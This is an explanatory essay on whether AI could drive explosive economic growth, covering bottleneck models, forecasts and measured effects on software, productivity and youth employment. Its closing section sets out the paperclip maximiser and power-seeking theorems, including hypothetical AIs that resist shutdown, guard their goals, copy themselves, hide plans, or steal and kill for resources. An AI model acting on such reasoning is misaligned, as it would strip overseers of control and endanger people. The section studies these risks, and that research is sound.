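- AI may find only the easier improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI that improves algorithms to a robot that helps to pick apples but takes only the low-hanging fruit.
- The number of automated researchers may stop growing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares gains in efficiency, which let the same hardware run more AI researchers, to population growth. Better AI researchers in fixed numbers could not keep up exponential progress, because each advance is harder than the last.

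The loop could also work inside AI laboratories and do little for the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise economic output. Software, games and mathematics give quick feedback on whether an answer is right, so AI might improve quickly in those areas and slowly in messier work.

### Bottlenecks

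Most economists who expect moderate growth have a more general version of this worry, which is that a few tasks machines can't do may hold back all the others. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such tasks weak links. For example, computers can invert a matrix (a table of numbers) extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks growth won't accelerate until machines can do the vast majority of the weak-link tasks.

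How much the remaining tasks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When the elasticity is below 1, every task is necessary, as cooking and washing up both are in a restaurant. At 0.5, one can calculate output by averaging the reciprocals of the amounts of each task and taking the reciprocal of the result.

Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks, and its output is 1 divided by the average of the reciprocals of the amounts done. If workers do an amount of 1 of each task, output is 1. If machines then do unlimited amounts of nine tasks for free, those nine reciprocals fall to zero, the average falls to 0.1, and output rises to 10. Output cannot go higher while the amount of the tenth task stays the same. But if all the workers from the other nine tasks move to the tenth, ten times as much of it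 gets done. Its reciprocal falls to 0.1, the average falls to 0.01, and output rises to 100.

| Share of tasks that machines do for free | Output if workers stay in their old tasks | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 1.05 times | 1.1 times |
| 50 per cent | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90 per cent | 10 times | 100 times |
| 95 per cent | 20 times | 400 times |

Unlimited free software would therefore add very little if software were a small part of the economy. But Erdil and Besiroglu's main reply uses the same arithmetic. A hundredfold increase is enormous, even though a tenth of the tasks still need people. Growth would average more than 30 per cent a year if the increase took less than about 17 years, and a little under 10 per cent if it took fifty.

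The last tasks to be automated add the most to output. Automating the first 5 per cent of tasks raises output by about a tenth, while going from 90 to 95 per cent quadruples it. If automation advanced at a steady pace, growth would be slow for a long time and then very fast. Jones and his critics can both accept this, so they disagree mostly about when, if ever, machines will take over the last few tasks.

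Erdil and Besiroglu argue that bottlenecks would prevent a massive increase only if the elasticity of substitution were below about a third, and they cite estimates for the United States of between 0.45 and 0.87. But those estimates are for substitution between capital and labour in general, which may differ from substitution between tasks machines can do and tasks they can't. The assumption of unlimited free work also overstates AI's effect. If machines added only nine times the existing human effort on every task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

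*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a weak-links model to project American growth. It is a draft, and Jones and Tonetti say its numbers may change. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), the paper suggests that output would be 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In the paper's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040, according to the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 per cent by then. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

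Physical work could be a lasting bottleneck. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if even one essential physical task cannot be automated, human labour remains necessary however much computing power there is. Other tasks may stay with people because AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised or customers want a human. Computers have long played better chess than people, but audiences still pay to watch human champions.

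Laws could also keep people in jobs that machines could do, such as in courtrooms and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the gains from lifting it would be so large. They cite England, which tried to stop its industrial technology from spreading abroad by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export machinery. Smugglers got workers, machines and blueprints out of the country from the 1780s onwards, and England repealed the bans in the 1840s. This suggests that one country can't keep a technology to itself, but it is weaker evidence that countries can't restrict a technology's use at home.

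Land and energy would limit growth only later. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people have built on only about 1.5 per cent of habitable land, and that sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use. But at 30 per cent a year, output grows a hundredfold in under 18 years and a thousandfold in about 26. Unless each unit of output needed less land and energy, explosive growth on Earth could last only a few decades.

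### What forecasters expect

The largest recent survey gives little support to forecasts of explosive growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises the survey, which covered the American economy. Researchers questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with outstanding forecasting records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026 (Wladawsky-Berger 2026). The median forecast was growth of 2.5 per cent a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 per cent in the medium run and 1.7 per cent in the long run.

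The economists gave a 14 per cent chance to rapid AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the economists' median growth forecast in this scenario was 3.3 per cent a year by 2030 and 3.5 per cent by 2050, while the AI experts' was 3.7 and 5.3 per cent. Most of these forecasters therefore think that even very capable AI would change output only moderately, so their modest growth forecasts are not only due to doubts about how capable AI will become.

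Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI becomes able to do most or all economic tasks, and they consider any estimate below 20 per cent unreasonably low. The survey's forecasts contradict this less than they appear to. A median forecast of 3.5 per cent growth still allows a substantial chance of much faster growth, and the forecasts end in 2050 rather than covering the whole century. The scenarios also differ, because AI that surpasses people at many tasks may still be unable to do 10 or 20 per cent of all tasks, and those will limit growth if they are bottlenecks.

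Opinion is even more divided outside the survey. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) contrasts the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who suggests that growth could reach 30 per cent a year or more by the end of the decade, with the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose estimates amount to an extra 0.12 per cent a year.

Forecasts about AI research point to more change than forecasts about the economy do. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* bases its scenario on the automation of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI will be able to build its own successor without help. They also cite a small METR study from August 2025, which asked whether effective computing power, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, would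 be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among forecasters with outstanding records. Clark's prediction could come true without any such acceleration, because progress at a fully automated laboratory would still slow down if improvements became hard enough to find.

### Growth and an unrecognisable world

Explosive growth would not by itself make the world unrecognisable. After a single year, the world would be 30 per cent richer but otherwise much the same. Even a far larger increase in output could give people more of what they already have. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that in most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the richest residents would multiply output by orders of magnitude, and would need no new technology if there were enough resources. Life in such a world would be very different and much better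 for most people, but it could still be described in terms of today's statistics and institutions.

How the growth came about could matter more than its size. If machines did all the work, most people could no longer earn a living from work. Trammell and Korinek expect labour's share of income to fall sharply, though wages themselves could rise or fall. Taxes, pensions and much of social life depend on paid work, so full automation could make those institutions obsolete even if growth reached only 10 per cent a year.

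The world could also change beyond recognition without explosive growth. Growth of 3 per cent a year multiplies output by about 370 over two centuries, so a steadily growing economy could become unrecognisable too, only much later. A catastrophe could transform the world sooner. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who mainly expects growth of about 5 per cent a year until everyone dies within seconds. Jones expects weak links to slow the benefits of AI but thinks they may speed up the risks, because damage to one essential link, such as the financial system, can badly harm everything that depends on it.

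Gross world product also counts mainly what people buy and sell. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if people spent most of their money on services from other people, measured growth could stay low even while energy use, computer chip production or military strength grew enormously. An AI that took over a desert and filled it with machines for its own use might add nothing to the statistics. A commenter on the LessWrong page *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* asks whether "grey goo", a mass of tiny machines that turn everything into copies of themselves, would count as GDP. In the commenter's scenario, if an AI's fastest way to build such machines is to earn a lot of money, growth will soar first, but if it is to hack secretly into laboratory equipment, the economy may look normal until the machines are ready.

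## The AI systems of 2025 and 2026: strong results, small measured change

Those forecasts are about machines that nobody has built yet. With the AI that people already use, we can at least check whether large gains in ability have so far brought large changes in the economy.

Gains in ability are easy to find. Anthropic gained 16 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites work by Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) in which AI systems matched or beat professionals nearly half the time on a fixed set of economically valuable tasks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company that attributed about 90 per cent of its code changes to AI by April 2026, up from almost none at the start of the study period.

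### From invention to adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the long process by which AI abilities affect the world into invention, product development, adoption and adaptation, and argue that these stages proceed at different speeds. If a model could read X-rays as well as a radiologist, a company might still need years to turn it into a product that hospitals can buy. A hospital that bought it might still pay a radiologist to check every scan. It would then save little until doctors, insurers and regulators agreed on which scans nobody needs to check, and inventing a better model would do little to speed up that agreement.

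American workers have nonetheless adopted generative AI faster than they adopted computers. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, compare AI with earlier technologies by counting the years since the first usable product. For generative AI, they count from GPT-2, a language model from February 2019. Seven years later, in the second quarter of 2026, 45 per cent of employed American adults used generative AI for their work. Computers took sixteen years to reach that level, counting from the first mass-market machines of 1977. AI had a head start because most office workers already had a computer and an internet connection.

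Firms have adopted AI more slowly than their workers. The US Census Bureau regularly surveys a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, according to the National Academies. Esposito and Zhang report that the share using AI in any business function rose from 17 per cent in November 2025 to 24 per cent in October 2026. The figure for October 2025 was 10 per cent, but the Bureau then asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, so the new wording probably explains most of the jump in November. Large firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts adoption around the turn of the year at 18 per cent of firms, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

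Some surveys find much higher adoption. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 former participants in its programme for small businesses, and 86 per cent said they used AI, as The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports. Owners who have taken part in such a programme are hardly typical, but even among them only 15 per cent had fully integrated AI into their core operations. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between adoption and adaptation, since reorganising a business around AI takes much longer than buying a subscription.

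### More code than software

Programmers took up generative AI early, and their work leaves a record at every step, so researchers can see where the gains shrink. For *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They matched each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because someone from the same year might have been using AI without the researchers knowing.

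The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, later agents write code alongside the developer, and the newest agents work on a task alone. For developers who adopted all three, Demirer and colleagues estimate these effects:

| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption, as a multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
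| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, because they still review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human work that follows. By Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate, that is low enough for bottlenecks to prevent a massive increase in output. But the figure of 0.25 comes from one industry and from tools that left much of the reviewing to people. An AI that could also do the reviewing would remove that bottleneck.

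The gains shrink further once software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues studied four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in two of the four, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. More of the new apps fail to attract even a modest audience. These apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data are not enough to tell which. The study also doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where some of the extra code may have gone.

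An earlier estimate is much smaller. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), the data page for a study of 160,000 developers, reports that AI writes about 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States and has raised programmers' online contributions by 3.6 per cent. The 180 per cent figure is higher at least partly because it applies to developers who had adopted every generation of tool, including the newest agents, and many developers had not.

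He and colleagues studied how the bottleneck formed inside one company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers had records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after they first used AI, and estimated what would have happened anyway from the output of developers whose AI use didn't change in the same months.

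The announcement itself made little difference. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The company got close to its target in the tenth month. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated tools soon reviewed more pull requests than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers did not have to undo or repair more of the changes than before, but some faults take longer to appear.

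This is one of the largest gains found in a working company, and He and colleagues regard it as an upper bound on what a typical firm could expect. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use. Developers chose when to start and how much to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. A pull request is only a rough measure of useful work, especially after management has made it the target.

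### Profits and national productivity

Outside software, most of the evidence comes from surveys of managers. The consultancy McKinsey ran one in May and June 2026 and received 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 per cent of respondents from firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller firms, the share stayed at 22 per cent. Yet only 37 per cent of respondents said AI had affected their organisation's earnings, about the same as the 39 per cent that Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) found in the previous survey. Respondents were judging their own firms and may not know what those firms would have earned without AI.

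A larger survey found even smaller effects. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, published answers from executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to the Japanese summary in @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), 69 per cent of the firms used AI, but 89 per cent had seen no effect on productivity over the previous three years and more than 90 per cent had seen none on employment. The executives used AI for an average of about an hour and a half a week. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, though 60 per cent expected no effect at their own firm, so much of that average comes from a minority with higher expectations.

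The average gain they reported for the past three years was about 0.3 per cent, or 0.1 per cent a year. The investment newsletter klementoninvesting points out in *High hopes* that this is in line with Daron Acemoglu's forecast for the coming decade. Such small forecasts follow from simple arithmetic. If AI cuts costs by 15 per cent on tasks that make up 5 per cent of the economy, the total saving is 0.15 × 0.05, or 0.75 per cent, which is less than 0.1 per cent a year over a decade. If it halved the cost of half of all tasks, the saving would be 25 per cent. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many tasks AI will take over and how soon, which a survey of the past three years can't settle.

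A gain of 0.1 per cent a year could easily go unnoticed in national statistics. Output per hour worked in American businesses grew by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The same release revised the previous quarter's annualised figure from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent, a change several times larger than the effect Acemoglu predicts.

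Productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. The difference is hard to attribute to AI because the faster period began three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic. Growth in the latest year was also no higher than the average since 2019, so it has not visibly accelerated as AI has spread. The share of output that goes to workers fell to 53 per cent, the lowest since records began in 1947. Economists expect automation to lower that share, but other things can lower it too.

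A stronger hint of AI's effect comes from the information sector, where one would expect to see it early. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that since the arrival of generative AI, productivity there has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the whole economy. The timing and the sector both fit AI but don't prove that it was the cause, and one sector can grow a good deal before the national total changes much.

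### The dispute over young workers

The most discussed sign that AI is affecting jobs comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen followed between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026, all at firms that used the payroll company ADP throughout that period. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, meaning how far language models could help with or take over an occupation's tasks.

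The study found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in its sample grew by about 6 per cent after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 4 per cent in the group of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three. Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more, and the losses were largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

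Critics accept that young workers are struggling but doubt that AI is the reason. The Harvard economist David Deming, in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), says junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared, and thinks remote work is the more likely cause. An analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also linked graduate unemployment to remote work and found that AI did not explain it. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that remote work could reduce junior hiring by making junior staff more costly to train. The think tank EPI adds in *Class of 2026* that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

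Brynjolfsson and his co-authors have a partial answer. The gap remains after they allow for remote work, and it widened from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. Something other than ChatGPT must have started a decline that began before its release, but that cause would have to keep growing to explain the recent widening. EPI's objection is about youth unemployment in general, which could rise for reasons unrelated to AI while AI changed which young people got hired.

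Brynjolfsson and his co-authors acknowledge that the evidence does not yet show that AI is responsible. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in their sample, which has too many large firms. Even if AI caused all of the relative shift among workers in their early twenties, the change would be narrow by the standards of the Industrial Revolution.

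Other studies find very little effect. Esposito and Zhang cite Danish research by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), which rules out effects larger than 2 per cent on earnings or hours two years after adoption. Esposito and Zhang's own comparison of 72 American industries found that those more exposed to AI lost slightly more jobs at existing workplaces, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

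### Electric motors and computers

Small effects at this stage have a precedent in the spread of computers. In 1987, when firms had already spent heavily on computers, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became known as Solow's paradox. American productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, nearly two decades after the first mass-market personal computers.

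Three years after Solow's remark, the economic historian Paul David compared computers with the electric motor. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. At first, owners often replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey factories. This change required new buildings, managers and habits, and took decades. Esposito and Zhang date the first usable product to the Niagara power line of 1896, and eight years later electric motors still supplied only about a tenth of factory power.

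Reorganisation can also lower measured productivity before raising it. Suppose a firm with 100 workers makes 100 units a day, then moves five workers to redesigning the work around AI. It now makes 95 units with the same staff, so measured productivity falls by 5 per cent. The five workers are developing a better way of working, but its value won't appear in the statistics until output rises.

New jobs are slow to appear in the statistics as well. By 1998, firms founded in 1978 or later employed 42 per cent of American payroll workers. A large share of the computer age's new jobs therefore came from firms that were new or not yet founded when it began. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies in which generative AI increased new firm formation by 10 to 20 per cent in the industries best placed to use it. Most of those firms are too young and small to show up in national employment figures.

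To see what this delay could hide, Esposito and Zhang modelled a 50 per cent increase in AI's efficiency. If the whole gain arrives at once, the hours that employers pay for fall by 4.6 per cent immediately, a drop that payroll data would have shown. If the same gain spreads over seven years, hours fall by at most 0.23 per cent and then recover, a dip too small to distinguish from no effect. The payroll figures are therefore evidence against a sudden shock, but they cannot distinguish slow diffusion from an AI that does little. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, and Esposito and Zhang both work for the AI company micro1, but their general point about the limits of the data seems sound.

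Spending on AI is another reason to expect more. Private AI investment in the United States rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025, according to Esposito and Zhang. Investors are hoping for future revenue, though. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* put AI revenue at about $50 billion a year, while investors would eventually need about $650 billion. AI companies' revenue has grown very fast since then, which is evidence that customers find the systems useful. But a firm can also pay for AI in the hope of gains it has yet to see, as many in the McKinsey survey seem to be doing.

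### A slow start or a low ceiling

People who expect a lot from AI can use the electric motor's slow start to explain away almost any disappointing figure, but many technologies had small effects at first and small effects later. If AI is only starting slowly, we should expect different evidence than if its effects will stay small, and some of those expectations can already be checked.

If adaptation is the obstacle, long-standing users should gain more than beginners. He and colleagues found that a 12 per cent gain at the start became a doubling after about nine months of use. The gain should also be larger where there is less to reorganise. In the same company, it was concentrated in newer codebases and barely present in the oldest ones, much as new factories could use electric motors better than old ones. Both findings support the slow-start explanation, at least for programming. They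 would be more convincing if the same pattern appeared in profits, or in firms organised around AI from the beginning.

The losses between code and finished software point the other way. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40 per cent and releases by about 10 per cent, so roughly a quarter of the gain carried through to releases. With all three generations of tools, the share fell to about a sixth. Releases still grew more than with autocomplete alone, but each improvement in writing code now adds less to them. If AI also takes over reviewing and testing, the share should rise. If it keeps falling as the tools improve, the total gain in releases will stay small for as long as people do the remaining work.

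If slow diffusion is the explanation, industries that use AI heavily should eventually differ from the rest in productivity and jobs. Esposito and Zhang expect the effects to appear first within occupations and in the hiring of beginners, and only later in the payroll totals of whole industries. The gap that Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found would then be an early sign. If industries that use AI heavily still look like the rest on both measures several years from now, a low ceiling becomes the better explanation. The same is true if more and more firms scale their agents but the share reporting higher earnings stays below 40 per cent.

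Short pauses in adoption are much weaker evidence. The Mint article was a response to Census figures from November 2025 that seemed to show AI use at work had stopped growing. Adoption, as measured by the Bureau's newer question, then rose by 7 percentage points in under a year.

Small yearly gains could still add up to a transformation. If AI added one percentage point to annual growth for a century, the economy would end up about 2.7 times as large as it would otherwise have been. An extra 0.1 percentage points a year over the same period would make it only about 10 per cent larger.

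Any ceiling that researchers find is also specific to the systems they studied. The AI of 2026 still leaves a good deal of work to people, which limits its effects, as do slow institutions. It is therefore not an example of an AI that could transform the world but fails to. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, suggests watching whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt to AI within years or are overwhelmed within months. So far, these institutions have had years to adapt. Computers did not noticeably raise American productivity growth until the mid-1990s, and if AI followed the same timetable from 2019, it would do so in the late 2030s. Narayanan and Kapoor could regard that pace as normal. For growth to reach 30 per cent a year by the end of this decade, the signs would have to appear much sooner.

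## The paperclip maximiser: an AI that remakes the world for any goal

Today's AI changes the world slowly, partly because people have to buy it, supervise it and act on its results. A superintelligence that acted on its own would depend on people much less. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Bostrom. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he imagines well-meaning programmers who mistakenly give a superintelligence the top goal of manufacturing paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

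The AI in this story isn't hostile to people, and its goal sounds harmless. If it would still remake the world, an AI with almost any other goal about the outside world might do so too. Building a superintelligence would then transform the world by default, and only a special kind of goal would prevent this.

### From paperclips to the whole Earth

The argument rests on two theses from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A machine could have all these skills and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. We therefore can't assume that a superintelligence would grow out of its interest in paperclips.

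According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate aims make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The computer scientist Omohundro had already called such aims "drives" in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people have no drive to fill in their tax returns but do it because not doing it would interfere with other things they want.

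One such aim is survival. Suppose the AI expects to make a billion paperclips, but there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will switch it off halfway through. That risk lowers its expected output by 5 million paperclips, so it would gain from preventing the shutdown if doing so meant giving up fewer paperclips than that. It might copy itself to other computers or hide its plans. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a chess robot whose maker keeps trying to unplug it. The robot has a reason to kill him, since its utility function doesn't penalise murder.

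The AI also has a reason to protect its goal. If someone changed the goal to making staples, there would be fewer paperclips in the future, which is worse by the AI's present goal. Bostrom thinks software has more reason to protect its goal than to survive, because a lost copy can be replaced as long as something with the same goal continues. He allows for exceptions, such as an AI taking on a new goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it.

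Efficiency and self-improvement follow in the same way, because the AI only has to improve its design once to keep benefiting from it. All these aims require resources, and so do the paperclips. In Omohundro's account, an AI would rather have resources sooner than later, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from taking them. It would explore space, where most resources are. When others own something useful to the AI, it might trade, manipulate, steal or murder to get it, depending on what works best.

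Humans own steel, land and power stations that the AI could use to make paperclips, and it could use the matter in their bodies too. A person who wants money usually wants other things as well, and at some point stops earning so they can enjoy them. The paperclip AI wants only paperclips and always prefers to have one more, so it has no such reason to stop. Omohundro thinks that if an AI wants real paperclips rather than a high number in its internal counter, it gains nothing by tampering with the counter.

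### A model of an indifferent agent

These arguments are informal, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) state the one about resources mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They first answer the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Someone playing a very strong chess program can't predict its moves, but can predict that it will win. Similarly, we might predict that an AI will gather resources even if we don't know how it will do so.

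Their universe consists of n regions. Each region i has a state s_i, which depends on what the agent does there. The agent scores the regions separately and adds up the scores:

U = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + … + U_n(s_n)

The agent also has a pool of resources. Some actions require resources, some use them up and some produce more. The agent chooses a plan that leads to the highest final value of U its resources allow.

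Let h be the region where people live. The agent is indifferent to h if U_h is the same whatever happens there. Such an agent may still interfere with h, because h may contain resources that are useful in other regions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for a region that needs some resources but uses none up permanently, and at some point produces new ones. Solar panels, for example, take energy to build but later give back more.

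They prove three theorems about when the agent takes resources from h:

- If h offers a cheap lunch that needs only resources the agent can spare, at least one of the agent's best plans takes resources from h.
- If those resources also allow the agent to achieve more elsewhere than it ever could without them, all of its best plans take resources from h.
- This remains true of an agent that cares about h, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the difference between the best and worst states of h, as the agent scores them.

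Suppose the paperclip AI can score 1,000 without the resources in h and 1,050 with them. If it is indifferent to h, it takes them for the extra 50 points. It still takes them if it values the best state of h 20 points more than the worst. If the difference is 80 points, the theorem doesn't determine whether it takes them. That depends on how many points the AI would lose by damaging h.

The theorems are weaker than the paperclip story, because an agent that put one solar panel in a desert would satisfy them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore add an example, the Bit Universe, in which the agent strips a region almost completely. Each region is a row of cells, each containing a 0, a 1 or an X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it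 cares about.

If the human region is 1011 and the only other region is 0000, an agent indifferent to humans burns all four human cells and uses the energy to fill the other region with 1s. The result is XXXX and 1111. In general, if the other regions have at least as many 0s as the human region has cells, every best plan burns all the human cells or all but one.

Caring about the human region doesn't help much if the agent wants the wrong thing there. An agent that also wanted 1s there would leave at most one 0, even if the people living there needed the 0s.

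Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer critics who expect a powerful AI to cooperate with people because trade is useful for almost any goal. They agree that the agent would trade whenever trade gained it more than force would, but they consider this a good reason to expect cooperation only if the AI is not much more powerful than all of humanity together. They also answer critics who expect an AI to find enough resources in space, arguing that an AI with plenty elsewhere would still have reason to use Earth's resources unless taking them used up more than it gained.

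The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. Much of the conclusion comes from the assumptions. The agent is nearly omniscient, stands outside the world it acts on and always finds the best plan. Its score depends only on the final state, so it loses nothing by taking time to collect resources first. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think a less able AI would also strip the region of its resources if it worked out how, but the model can't be used to predict when it would start.

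### Counting the goals that favour power

The model describes what a given agent does. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead asked what share of all possible goals would lead an agent to seek power. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves from state to state and each move depends only on its present state and action. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible.

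In a small example, an agent can either press its own off switch or walk into a room with three doors. The switch and the doors each lead to a different final state, where the agent stays for ever, so only that state's reward matters in the long run. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. The off state has the highest reward in only 6 of them, and in the other 18 the optimal policy avoids the switch.

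The result holds beyond those particular numbers because of a symmetry. If a reward function makes switching off best, swapping the reward of the off state with that of any state behind a door gives a reward function that makes walking on best. Turner and colleagues prove that many environments in which someone can shut down or destroy the agent have such symmetries. In these environments, "most" reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

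"Most" here means at least half of the rearrangements of any given reward function. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to at least three-quarters for one of the earlier paper's examples. It adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice for Pac-Man.

Power in these theorems is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), explains that a person in physical restraints has little power because restraints make most goals harder to pursue. An agent can gain power in this sense by keeping away from a cliff, without taking anything from anyone. To get from this to power over people, we must also assume that people have what the agent needs or stand in its way.

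The theorem about optimal policies also doesn't apply directly to systems that people train. Training produces behaviour that earns reward but may be far from optimal. Like the cleaning robot, the trained system may also end up with a goal other than reward. And developers choose reward functions deliberately, so even if three-quarters of the rearrangements favour avoiding the off switch, they can pick one from the remaining quarter and reward the system for switching off when asked.

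*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* deals with part of this problem by dropping the assumption that the system acts optimally. The argument requires only that adjusting some setting, such as the reward used in training, could direct the system to any of the outcomes in much the same way. If the doors lead to more outcomes than the switch does, most settings send the system to the doors, even if it often makes mistakes. But the argument still rests on a count of settings, so it is a good reason to worry about goals that arise by accident and a weaker one when developers have selected and tested a system for the behaviour they want.

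### Whether real systems would be maximisers

Both pieces of mathematics are about agents that maximise some score. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace questions whether advanced AI would be goal-directed in this strong sense. She describes a spectrum from true utility maximisers to systems that only loosely behave as if they had goals, with humans somewhere in between. A system could be very useful, and even pursue long projects, without looking for the single highest-scoring plan.

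Omohundro argues that AIs would move towards the strong end by themselves. In a 2008 talk, published as Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, he imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles for ever, using up fuel without being better off, and rivals could exploit the inconsistency to take the person's money. He expects an AI that can examine its own design to remove every such weakness and so become an agent that maximises expected utility.

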